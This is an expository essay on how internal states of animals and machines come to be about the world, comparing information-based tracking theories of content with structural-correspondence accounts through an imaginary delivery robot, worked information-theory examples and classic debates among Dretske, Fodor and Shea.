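# Tracking, isomorphism and correspondence: how internal states carry information about the environment

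## What has to be explained when an internal state is about something

Some states inside animals and machines are about things outside them. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that matters for memory and navigation, fire according to where the rat is, and the rat's route to food depends on that firing. A chess program keeps a record of where the pieces stand. Philosophers call this property aboutness, or intentionality, which in this technical sense has no special link to intending to do something. Most things lack it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that a belief can be about icebergs but an iceberg is not about anything. A state can also be about something far away or something that does not exist, as when people believed in Poseidon. In the nineteenth century Franz Brentano took aboutness to be the mark of the mental and held that no physical thing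 could have it. Much of the recent work tries to prove him wrong by finding which physical facts make a state about one thing and not another. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the content question and reports that it has no agreed answer.

Two relations recur in the proposed answers. A state tracks an external condition when it varies reliably with that condition, as the column in a thermometer varies with the temperature. A set of internal states structurally corresponds to a set of external things when a pattern among the states mirrors a pattern among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Structural correspondence is distinct from the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true when it agrees with the facts. Structural correspondence might help explain why internal states are about anything, and someone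 can accept it while holding any theory of truth.

An imaginary delivery robot that carries parcels round an office building has both relations. Its door sensor switches its output from 0 to 1 when there is a closed door ahead. Its memory contains a floor plan, with an entry for each room and a link between two entries wherever a doorway joins the rooms. The robot also has a memory slot for "the door in front of me", which picks out whichever door the robot is facing so that the rest of the program can send that door the command to open. The slot contains no colour, width or room number. The sensor tracks closed doors, the floor plan corresponds to the building's layout, and the slot does something closer to pointing. An engineer could easily say what each of them is about, but it is much harder to explain what makes the engineer right.

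### Vehicle and content

The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing or the voltage on the sensor's output wire. The content is what the vehicle is about or, where the vehicle can be right or wrong, the condition that would make it right. The vehicle causes the behavior. When the sensor's output goes to 1, a voltage rises and the wheels stop. The content, a closed door ahead, is outside in the corridor, and it makes stopping sensible.

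Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the distinction between vehicle and content with an adding device. The device computes addition if some of its physical states can be paired with numbers so that going into the state paired with *n*, and then into the state paired with *m*, always causes it to go into the state paired with *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. Egan adds that anyone can pair physical states with numbers, or with anything else. This is why most theorists want a stronger relation to single out the pairing that counts.

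In an artificial neural network, the vehicles are harder to point to than a voltage. A network is a program that passes lists of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of a whole layer at one moment form a vector, which is a point in activation space, a space with one axis per unit. The weights start out more or less random. Training runs the network on many examples, measures how far its output is from a target, and adjusts each weight to reduce the gap. For a language model, the target is usually the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Engineers choose the target and the data, but nobody decides what a given unit will respond to. Landau and Keren (2026) note in *The Concept of Representation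 in ML* that when a network learns to classify images from raw pixels, early layers may come to act as edge detectors and later ones may become sensitive to parts of objects. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), some neurons in language models activate for geographic entities and others for expressions of time.

The vehicle in a network might be a single unit, a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of activity across many units), or a whole region of that space; *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up Shea's suggestion that vehicles could be sets of points. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside a model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The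 word therefore covers both vehicle and content. "Representation" is also used loosely, for any pattern of activations. Landau and Keren think this usage serves engineers well enough, but it leaves open whether the pattern is about anything.

### Meaning that can be false

Smoke means fire, and the word "fire" means fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that "means" has different senses in the two cases, which can be separated by testing whether someone can consistently say that a sign means something is so while denying that it is so. Nobody can consistently say that a patient's spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, yet someone can consistently add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the bell nonnatural.

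Natural meaning is everywhere, since it requires only that one thing depend on another in the right circumstances. The rings in a stump, for example, naturally mean the age of the tree. Thoughts, like the bell, can mean something that is not so. A parent's belief that a child has measles has the same content when the child is healthy, but is then false. Suppose a wardrobe left in the corridor sets off the robot's door sensor. If the sensor's 1 has only natural meaning, it did not mean a door on this occasion, and there was no error. Calling it a false alarm credits it with the other sort of meaning. Fred Dretske, whom Egan quotes, thought it central that a system's getting things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system could also have got them wrong.

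### Underived content

The bus bell has its meaning because bus crews and passengers have an arrangement, and the same goes for the sign % and red octagons at road junctions. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a printed sentence about Napoleon's exile, which is about Napoleon because people who know about him use it that way. Content of this kind is derived. Even an excellent likeness may have only derived content. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) imagines a slab whose accidental markings match the town of Twin Peaks. The markings represent nothing until somebody makes a stencil of them and gives it to a friend who plans to visit the town.

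Thoughts cannot all get their content the way words do. If the word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats, those thoughts must get their content from somewhere, and appealing to further thoughts or mental images only postpones the question. Shea concludes that at least some mental representations have underived content, which a state has without anyone assigning or interpreting it.

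The distinction is especially important for machines, because their content can always be derived from a designer. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain internal state, and occasionally a slug does too, which counts as an error. If someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa of those years was struck from the same metal stock, the local coin puts it into the same state, and the American quarter now counts as a slug. What counts as an error has changed because the owners want something different from the machine, even though nothing inside it has changed.

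Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, used this machine to argue against underived content. Dretske, Jerry Fodor and John Searle agreed that no deep fact settles what the coin machine's state means, but insisted that there is such a fact about a human thought. Dennett replied that the same pragmatic rules of interpretation govern both. The dispute is partly about how much "underived" implies. Dennett counts Ruth Millikan as an ally, yet on Millikan's theory natural selection can fix what a state is about without an interpreter, which is underived content by the definition above. Dennett's real target is the stronger claim that there is always a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not any observer could discover it.

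Dennett also remarks that the familiar case against artefacts (an encyclopedia on a computer is only a tool, so a chess program is only a tool, so any robot would be too) is a persuasive theme but not really an argument. That seems right. The delivery robot's engineers gave its states plenty of derived content, but it does not follow that those states have no underived content. Whether they have any depends on what underived content requires.

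### Four demands

An account of content has to allow for error. If a rat's hippocampal cells fire as they would at some other spot in the maze, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea points out that psychologists explain failure by misrepresentation, just as they explain success by correct representation. This is puzzling because the mistake is a mismatch with something outside the rat, and the cells fire and affect other cells in the same way whether or not the rat is at the spot the firing indicates. Information alone does not explain the difference between correct and incorrect representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person wearing prism glasses, which flip the incoming image, with a person who sees normally. The wearer at first reaches left for things on the right. Yet both people's internal states depend statistically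 on the scene to the same degree, so a theory that equates representing with carrying information gives no grounds for calling the wearer's states wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the same demand of artificial networks, listing the possibility of misrepresentation among its conditions for a network to represent anything.

An account also has to pick out one content among many candidates. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and an element of some visual texture. The robot sensor's 1 likewise correlates with a closed door, any flat upright surface, and a certain pattern of reflected signal. The catch-all candidate "door or wardrobe or anything else that sets it off" is especially problematic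 because, on that reading, the sensor is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. However, Shea requires contents to be only as determinate as the explanations that use them, and if the robot would succeed and fail in exactly the same situations under two descriptions, there may be no basis for choosing between them.

An account of what makes an internal state about something must also explain why the relation runs in one direction. A floor plan is about a building, but the building is not about the floor plan, although each matches the other equally well. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) considered this asymmetry, along with one other objection, enough to refute the view that representation is resemblance. Statistical dependence raises the same difficulty because it is symmetrical too. Fodor notes that one can find out about the weather from a barometer and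 about the barometer from the weather, since a storm is good evidence of a low reading. Baker and colleagues accept the consequence that, if representing is only carrying information, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes.

Finally, the explanation must not assume what it is meant to explain. Fodor gives the required form: "*R* represents *S*" is true if and only if *C*, where the condition *C* contains no word like "means", "refers" or "believes". Grice's analysis of nonnatural meaning fails this test. On his analysis, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to have an effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention, and intentions are already about things. This was not a fault for Grice's purposes, but it would be in a theory of where intentions get their content. It is easy to reason in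 the same circle about the robot, for example by saying that the sensor's 1 means a door because the control program takes it to mean a door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* identifies this as the recurring problem for causal theories, whose ways of separating relevant causes from irrelevant ones repeatedly risk presupposing meaning. Shea grants that an account free of such notions may not exist, and thinks the only way to find out is to try to build one.

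### The photograph of a twin

Suppose somebody photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe used a case like this one to challenge "picture" theories, which explain representation by likeness. The photograph looks exactly as much like Trudy as it does like Judy, so likeness cannot be what makes it a photograph of Judy. Nor does it have to look much like her. A blurred shot in bad light is still of Judy, because she stood in front of the camera and played the right part in producing the picture. Fodor's other objection to resemblance has the same basis. However similar two tigers are, prints left by one were not left by the other.

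The robot's plan can also fit two places equally well. If the third and fourth floors of the building have the same layout, a plan of the third fits the fourth perfectly, so its fit cannot explain why it is a plan of the third rather than the fourth. Perhaps it is a plan of the third because someone surveyed that floor to draw it, or because the robot uses it to steer there.

Causal origin succeeds where likeness fails, but "the right part" needs a good deal of explanation. The flash, the lens and the photographer's finger also helped to produce the photograph, and it is not a photograph of any of them. Error is even harder to explain. Fodor argues that if a state's truth condition is whatever caused it, the state is always true, because its cause must have occurred. The photograph of Judy avoids this problem only because it can also be judged in a second respect. Who was in front of the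 camera determines whom it is of, and likeness determines how accurately it shows her. Shea also combines ingredients in treating the general case. Correlation alone would give every state far too many contents, and correspondence alone would make representation almost universal, but each remains a plausible ingredient in a theory that also says what the system does with the state.

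## Tracking: states that vary with the world

The simplest proposal about content is that a state is about whatever it tracks, whether the link is causal or only statistical. Some philosophers use "tracking" more broadly. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, also counts theories based on biological function or structural similarity as tracking theories. The narrower relation can be measured exactly using information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948 to help engineers reproduce messages at a distance.

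### How closely a sensor follows a door

Suppose that half the doors the delivery robot meets are open, and that its sensor is right 90 per cent of the time whether the door is open or closed. Before the sensor responds, an engineer in another room can only guess at the door's state, as with the toss of a fair coin. Shannon's measure of this uncertainty is entropy. For a condition *S* with possible states *s*, the entropy is

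*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

which comes to 1 bit when there are two equally likely states. Once the engineer sees the output *R*, the odds are 90 to 10 instead of even, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which the uncertainty falls:

*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A perfect sensor would score 1 bit, and a sensor whose output had nothing to do with doors would score 0.

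Individual outputs can have scores too. Out of 100 doors, the sensor gives a 1 for 45 of the 50 closed doors and 5 of the 50 open ones, so a 1 raises the probability of a closed door from 0.5 to 45/50, or 0.9. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, measures a signal's information about a state as the logarithm of the state's new probability divided by its old one. A 1 therefore scores log₂(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, for a closed door and log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.32 bits, for an open one. The average of these scores, weighted by how often each case arises, is again 0.53 bits.

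The same sensor does worse in a building where only 5 doors in 100 are closed. A reading of 1 raises the probability of a closed door from 0.05 to about 0.32, and the mutual information falls to about 0.12 bits, although nothing inside the sensor has changed. How well a state tracks a condition depends partly on the surroundings, so any such figure has to be calculated over a particular range of situations.

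Fodor's point about barometers and the weather also holds for mutual information, because *I*(*S*; *R*) always equals *I*(*R*; *S*). *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives two measures from mutual information. Dividing it by the entropy of an external feature gives sensitivity, which is high when someone could infer the feature from the neural response. Dividing it by the entropy of the response gives specificity, which is high when someone could infer the response from the feature. In the building with few closed doors, the sensor's sensitivity is about 0.40 and its specificity about 0.20. But swapping the labels "feature" and "response" would just swap the two numbers, so they are not enough to determine which side is the representation.

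A theorist can break the symmetry by requiring a representation to be caused by what it represents. The door then no longer represents the sensor, but sunburn still represents sunlight. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that everything in a causal chain carries information about its causes and effects, so information cannot explain why some states are representations and most are not.

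### Certainty or a raised probability

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) built a theory of content on information. According to *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about its own room, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because only a different temperature in its own room would have changed its reading. The robot's sensor does not meet Dretske's standard. Its reading of 1 does not carry the information that the door is closed, because there is still a one in ten chance that the door is open.

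Dretske gave three reasons for insisting on certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that the door is closed (probability 0.91) and that the lights are off (0.91) without carrying the information that both are true, since the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, information would get lost in copying. Dretske held what he called the xerox principle, that if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*. But if the robot radios its sensor's output to a control room over a link that is also right 90 per cent of the time, the message is correct only 82 per cent of the time. Third, any threshold below 1 seems arbitrary. Dretske wanted information to yield knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know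 that it is red.

The obvious objection is that hardly any signal makes anything certain. Dretske replied that people assess a signal against a background they treat as fixed. For example, nobody who reads a voltmeter considers whether its spring has turned to putty. This helps with remote possibilities, but Scarantino points out that children do ring doorbells and run away, so the probability of a visitor when the bell rings is below 1. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and Information*, replied to the xerox argument that we should expect information to decay along a chain in the real world. This seems the better view of sensors and nerves, though it means giving up Dretske's link between information and knowledge.

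Later accounts therefore set a weaker requirement. Scarantino's requires only that the signal change the probability of the condition, given some background data. According to Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Shea's theory likewise uses any correlation in which the internal state changes the probability of an external one. The robot's sensor easily meets this requirement, but it does so for many other conditions too, because a 1 also changes the probability that there is a wardrobe ahead and that the office has shut for the night.

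Lowering the standard is also not enough to explain error. On Dretske's definition there is no false information, so a signal cannot carry the information that a door is closed when it is open. On the weaker definition, an output of 1 can raise the probability that the door is closed even when it is open. This is not yet an error, because the output did raise that probability. The output is mistaken only if its content is that the door *is* closed, and a theory of content has to explain why it has that content.

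### Dogs, foxes and poor light

Suppose a brain state, DOG, occurs whenever a person sees a dog and also whenever they see a fox in poor light. The response to the fox should count as an error, but the disjunction problem arises again, since DOG might mean *dog or fox in poor light*. Measuring information makes the problem worse. Suppose that of 100 animals the person meets, 40 are dogs, 10 are foxes in poor light and 50 are animals that do not trigger DOG. Given DOG, the probability of a dog is 0.8, but the probability of a dog or a fox in poor light is 1. The mutual information between DOG and dogs is about 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for the disjunction. DOG therefore has the disjunctive content both under Dretske's definition and if content is whatever has the highest mutual information with the state.

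Confusable animals are only some of the unwanted causes of thoughts about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Someone who thinks of dogs on hearing this question has made no error, since they haven't mistaken the question for a dog. A theory therefore has to exclude some causes from a thought's content even when the thought isn't a mistake.

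### Why information favours the near end of the chain

Dogs affect a person's brain through light, the retina and the optic nerve. The distance problem is to explain why DOG is about the dog at the far end of this chain and not the image on the retina. Egan thinks a notable weakness of information-based theories is that everything along the chain seems to qualify as content.

The difficulty has a formal basis. Let *D* be the distant condition, *N* the near input through which it acts, and *R* the internal state. To say that *D* affects *R* only through *N* is to say that anyone who knew *N* would learn nothing more about *R* from knowing *D* as well, or *I*(*R*; *D* | *N*) = 0. The information that *D* and *N* together carry about *R* splits up in two ways:

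*I*(*R*; *D*, *N*) = *I*(*R*; *N*) + *I*(*R*; *D* | *N*) = *I*(*R*; *D*) + *I*(*R*; *N* | *D*)

Because *I*(*R*; *D* | *N*) is zero and no mutual information is ever negative, it follows that

*I*(*R*; *N*) = *I*(*R*; *D*) + *I*(*R*; *N* | *D*) ≥ *I*(*R*; *D*)

The state never carries more information about the distant condition than about the near input. This is a form of the data processing inequality, which *the problem of information* (2016) explains as the principle that no transformation of measurements can add information about the world. The two quantities are equal only if someone who already knows the distant condition would learn nothing more about the state from the input.

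The robot's sensor picks up a reflected signal. Suppose the reflection matches the state of the door 95 per cent of the time, and the output matches the reflection about 94.4 per cent of the time. The output then matches the door 90 per cent of the time, as before. It carries 0.53 bits about the door and 0.69 bits about the reflection, so a theory that assigns the content with the highest mutual information makes the sensor a detector of reflections. Artiga and Sebastián discuss a similar case in the brain, the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. Its activity will normally depend more closely on earlier activity in the visual pathway than on faces, so on such a theory it would represent that earlier activity.

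The inequality applies to the state's sensory input as a whole, not to each part of it. If DOG occurs both when the person sees a dog and when the person hears one bark, it may carry more information about dogs than about doggy sights alone, but it cannot carry more about dogs than about the whole sensory input. However, "a doggy sight or a doggy sound" is a disjunction, so a theorist with a principled way to exclude disjunctions would have the beginnings of an answer to the distance problem. The inequality also implies that a language model whose only input is text carries at least as much information about the text as about anything the text describes.

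The usual laboratory method of separating rival contents can't help here either. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, in which all the ripe apples are red, so a neural response to redness would look like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to include ripe green apples. If the response carries no information about ripeness once the experimenters hold colour fixed, it was a response to colour. The method is sound for colour and ripeness, but if someone applies it to the robot by holding the reflection fixed, the output carries no further information about the door, so the test also counts against the door as the content of the output.

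### Normal conditions and periods of learning

One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Tree rings give a tree's age only if the weather has been ordinary, and DOG might likewise mean whatever causes it in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. This would exclude foxes, LSD and electrodes. Stampe proposed something similar in 1977 under the name "fidelity conditions".

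These conditions do not rule out retinal images, since dogs produce them in good light too. Fodor raised two further difficulties in 1984. If only dogs in good light cause DOG under these conditions, its content might be *dog in good light*, because the light is as much a part of the cause as the dog. And even if DOG means *dog* when the light is good, the theory has to explain why it still means *dog* at dusk, when it could just as well mean *dog or fox*. The theory relies on the content staying the same in both conditions, which is what it was meant to explain.

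For Dretske, the special conditions were those of a past period of learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The structure then has the role of carrying that information. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has failed in its role, and the child has a false belief. Dretske could also explain why a child who learns about water does not learn a concept of oxygen, although all water contains oxygen. The child does not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen.

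Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also raised a more serious problem, which is that the lessons fit *dog or fox in poor light* as well as they fit *dog*. If a fox had appeared in poor light the day before a child finished learning about dogs, it would have triggered the same structure that it triggers the day after. An explanation of content cannot choose between the two by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about dogs. Many philosophers have kept Dretske's idea of an information-carrying role but looked to natural selection, instead of a teacher, to assign it.

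### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, ranks a state's causes by how they depend on one another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, a state *R* means *X* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that *X*s cause *R*.
2. For every *Y* that is not an *X*, if *Y*s as such actually cause *R*, then their causing *R* depends asymmetrically on *X*s' causing *R*.
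3. This dependence is synchronic, which means that it holds at a single time and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

The second condition is the most important. Foxes cause DOG only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing DOG, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped (because people's eyesight improved, say), dogs would still cause it. The fox connection therefore depends on the dog connection and not the other way round. The question about Fido likewise brings dogs to mind only because dogs can. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell because they had first salivated at food. Salivation does not mean *food*, and after training the bell would still make the dogs salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

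Because the theory appeals to laws, it might even cover thoughts about unicorns. A law could connect unicorns with a certain mental state even though there are no unicorns. Mutual information cannot account for these thoughts, since a condition that never occurs has zero entropy and no state can carry information about it. But the appeal to laws does not explain how astronomers could think about Vulcan, a planet that turned out not to exist, because laws connect properties and not individuals.

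The theory has trouble with other cases. An electrode could trigger DOG whether or not dogs could, which violates the second condition. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. If either had stopped causing the thought of jade, the other would have stopped too. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory cannot count jadeite, nephrite or jade as the content of the thought.

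Retinal images are again a problem. If dogs caused DOG through a single kind of image, the connection between dogs and DOG would depend on the connection between the image and DOG, but not vice versa, because the image would still trigger DOG if dogs came to look different. By Fodor's conditions, DOG would then mean the image. In reality, dogs cause DOG through many different sights and sounds, so no one connection supports all the others, and the theory may assign DOG no content at all.

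Perhaps the most damaging objection concerns why a fox should be able to cause a particular neurochemical event only because a dog can. The natural explanation is that the event means *dog* and the person mistakes the fox for a dog, but this assumes what the theory is supposed to explain. The theory's conditions are also intricate enough to raise a general worry of Egan's, that if a relation is too complicated, it is unclear why that relation, rather than some other, should determine meaning.

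### Choosing the best statistical match

Other repairs return to probabilities and make the choice of content a competition. In Usher (2001), *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state the theory as two conditions. A state *R*ᵢ represents *S*ᵢ when

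1. *P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ᵢ) > *P*(*R*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) for every other candidate *S*ⱼ, and
2. *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ) > *P*(*S*ᵢ | *R*ⱼ) for every other internal state *R*ⱼ.

The first condition requires that dogs trigger DOG more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The second requires that DOG be better evidence of a dog than any other state is. A state that responds to all mammals may respond to dogs, but it does not represent them, because a dog is less likely to be present when that state occurs than when DOG occurs.

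Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that this makes error a normal result of noisy categorisation rather than a sign of malfunction. It even allows for states that are usually wrong. A nervous animal might become alarmed 90 per cent of the time when a predator rustles the grass and 10 per cent of the time when the wind does. If the wind causes 99 per cent of the rustles, about 92 per cent of the alarms are false. The first condition still favours the predator over the wind, by 0.9 to 0.1.

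Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) uses only the first kind of comparison and applies only to mental terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. A term refers to the kind that has triggered it at the highest rate over the person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with three kinds:

| Kind | Encounters | Times the term occurred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
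| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The term refers to K2 because K2 triggers it more reliably, although K1 has triggered it more often. The term cannot refer to "dog or fox in poor light", which is not a natural kind. Electrodes don't affect what the term refers to for someone who has never had one implanted, because only actual encounters count. A city child is a harder case. If the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" makes the child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do, and if questions count as a natural kind, then the child's thought refers to the question.

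Artiga and Sebastián object to theories of this type with the example of a predator that avoids honeybees and therefore also avoids droneflies, harmless insects that look like them. If each insect triggers the predator's avoidance state 60 per cent of the time, neither qualifies as what the state represents. If droneflies trigger it slightly more often, these theories imply that it represents droneflies, which leaves unexplained why the predator refuses harmless food. Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result in a case about animals choosing mates. The result is hard to accept for the predator, since bees' stings explain why it has the state at all. Usher's second condition also allows only one state to represent a given thing, yet one brain area may follow a moving object by sight while another follows it by sound.

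The distance problem also remains. Rupert might exclude retinal images because they are not natural kinds. Artiga and Sebastián reply that if photons and patterns of neural activity are natural kinds, Rupert's theory will select them as what a state represents, and if they are not, nobody could represent them, though people plainly can. On Eliasmith's theory, a state represents the cause with which it has the highest statistical dependence. He tries to exclude the steps of the system's own computation, but the light outside the eye is still a candidate, and the exclusion wrongly rules out states that are about other states of the brain or body.

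More recently, Heemskerk has argued that a state's content is the item with which it has the most mutual information, but only among candidates already narrowed down by the system's function. The right function can exclude the retinal image from those candidates. Artiga and Sebastián anticipated this kind of reply, and doubted whether information would still contribute much to determining content if function had to select the distant content when the statistics favor the retinal image.

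### Why sensors and signals are useful

Tracking is more successful at explaining why a sensor is useful. Suppose the robot loses one minute when it stops at an open door and three when it runs into a closed one. Without a sensor, its best policy is to stop at every door, which wastes 50 minutes per 100 doors. If it stops only when the output is 1, it hits 5 closed doors and stops needlessly at 5 open ones, losing 20 minutes in total. This explanation requires neither certainty nor a solution to the disjunction problem. However, the sensor's value depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes, as well as on the 0.53 bits. If a collision wasted ten minutes, the robot would do best to stop even when the output was 0, so the sensor would be useless.

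The same reasoning applies to signals between animals. When one vervet monkey gives the alarm call for an eagle, the probability that an eagle is nearby goes up for every monkey in earshot. Taking cover requires little effort, and an eagle may kill a monkey that stays exposed, so it can be worth responding to calls that are usually false. Accuracy also requires resources. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, argues that representations are primarily vehicles for transmitting information, and that they balance the faithfulness of signals against the resources needed to send and store them and the computation needed to encode and decode them.

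How much time the robot loses depends on doors. Reflections themselves do not delay it, and responding perfectly to reflections would not help it in a building where they were unrelated to doors. So any explanation of why the sensor is useful must mention doors, even though its output carries more information about reflections.

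## Isomorphism: patterns that mirror patterns

The delivery robot's floor plan stays the same all day, whichever doors the robot meets, and the program can consult it while the robot is charging with no door in sight. If the plan is about the building, that is probably because the links between its entries mirror the doorways between the rooms. Mathematics has an exact definition of this kind of mirroring.

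### When two structures match

A relational structure is a set of things and one or more relations among them. Suppose one wing of the office building has five rooms in a row (a lobby, a post room, a kitchen, an office and a store), with a doorway between each room and the next. The things are the rooms, and the relation *H*, "joined by a doorway", holds between neighbours. The robot's plan of the wing is another relational structure. Its things are five memory entries, and its relation *V* is "linked".

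On Shea's definition, a structural correspondence between *V* and *H* is a function *f* that assigns a thing to each vehicle, leaves no thing out, and satisfies the following condition for every pair of vehicles *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ:

*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

For the robot, this means that two entries are linked exactly when a doorway joins the rooms they stand for. A single missing or extra link breaks the correspondence. The condition has the same form for relations among three or more things.

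If *f* never assigns the same thing to two vehicles, it is an isomorphism. Shea's definition also allows a looser match, a homomorphism, in which several vehicles share a thing. Suppose the plan contains two entries for the kitchen. The condition still holds as long as both kitchen entries have links to the post room and the office, and none to each other, since no doorway leads from the kitchen to itself. (Mathematicians often mean something weaker by "homomorphism". They require joined rooms wherever there are linked entries, but not the converse.)

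Two things can have the same structure even when their parts are completely different in kind. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, describes a map of who knows whom in a group of people. Each person has a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever those people are acquainted. The dots don't look like the people, and a line is nothing like an acquaintance, but the map has the same structure as the group because the lines join the right pairs of dots.

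### Likeness between relations

Ordinary maps are slightly misleading examples of isomorphism, because on a map space stands for space. Shea calls this a first-order resemblance. A cruder form of the idea holds that each internal state is a likeness of its own object. This cannot be literally true, since, as Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues remark in a passage Jacobson quotes in *Anxiety about the internal*, a chair does not fit into the human skull. *Renewing the respect for similarity* adds that a likeness in the head, such as a mental image, would only postpone the problem.

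In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a second-order isomorphism instead, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they stand for. No state has to resemble the thing it stands for. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes Shepard as saying that the relations "among objects as imagined" must to some degree mirror those among the same objects as perceived.

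Suppose the robot carries parcels weighing 1, 2 and 6 kilograms, and a layer of two units in its network responds to them with the activations (0, 0), (3, 4) and (15, 20). The weights differ by 1, 4 and 5 kilograms, and the corresponding distances in activation space are 5, 20 and 25. Two activation patterns are close together exactly when the parcels are close in weight, although none of the patterns is itself heavy. In terms of Shea's condition, the parcels and the patterns share the four-place relation "*a* is nearer to *b* than *c* is to *d*".

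Neuroscientists apply this idea in representational similarity analysis. They tabulate how much a system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, do the same for another system, and correlate the two tables. They don't need to match individual neurons between the systems. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, they use the method to find brain regions that represent stimuli in similar ways, to look for neural codes shared across species, and to test computer models of the brain. The similarity it measures comes in degrees, whereas Shea's condition either holds or fails.

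### Reasoning about a stand-in

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists Chris Swoyer, Robert Cummins, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among the philosophers who base mental representation on structural correspondence. Swoyer mainly argues that a structural correspondence lets someone draw conclusions about one structure by reasoning about the other.

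The robot does this when it plans a route from the lobby to the store by searching for the shortest chain of links between the two entries. Linked entries always stand for joined rooms, so the robot can take every step in the chain. Joined rooms also always have linked entries, so the search can't miss a shorter route. The conclusion about the building therefore depends on both halves of "if and only if". An isomorphism supports many more inferences because, as Shea (2013) notes in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, when two mathematical structures are isomorphic, everything true in one is true in the other. A homomorphism is less dependable. For example, a program that counted the entries in the plan with two kitchens would wrongly count six rooms in the wing.

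This kind of reasoning can also extend to things the system has had no contact with. In Shea's example, an unlabelled point on a map picks out a particular place by its distances from the other points. The robot's plan could likewise include a store that the robot has never entered. A theory based on tracking has difficulty explaining this, because nothing in the store has yet affected the robot.

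Cummins, O'Brien and Opie add an argument about causes. In Cummins's example, which Shea describes in detail, a driverless car that cannot detect walls has to get through a winding track. The car contains a card with a slit cut along its length. As the car rolls forward, cogs on the rear axle pull the card past a pin that sits in the slit and steers the front wheels. Where the slit lies to the right of centre, the car turns right. If the bends in the slit match the bends in the track, and the car starts at the right place, it reaches the end without touching the walls.

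The example is attractive because the slit's shape both makes the card a stand-in for the track, by matching it, and steers the car, by pushing the pin. A printed instruction to turn left is different, since its meaning comes from a convention and its letters could have had any other shape. The example also separates correspondence from tracking, at least for the card, because the slit would stay the same if someone moved a wall.

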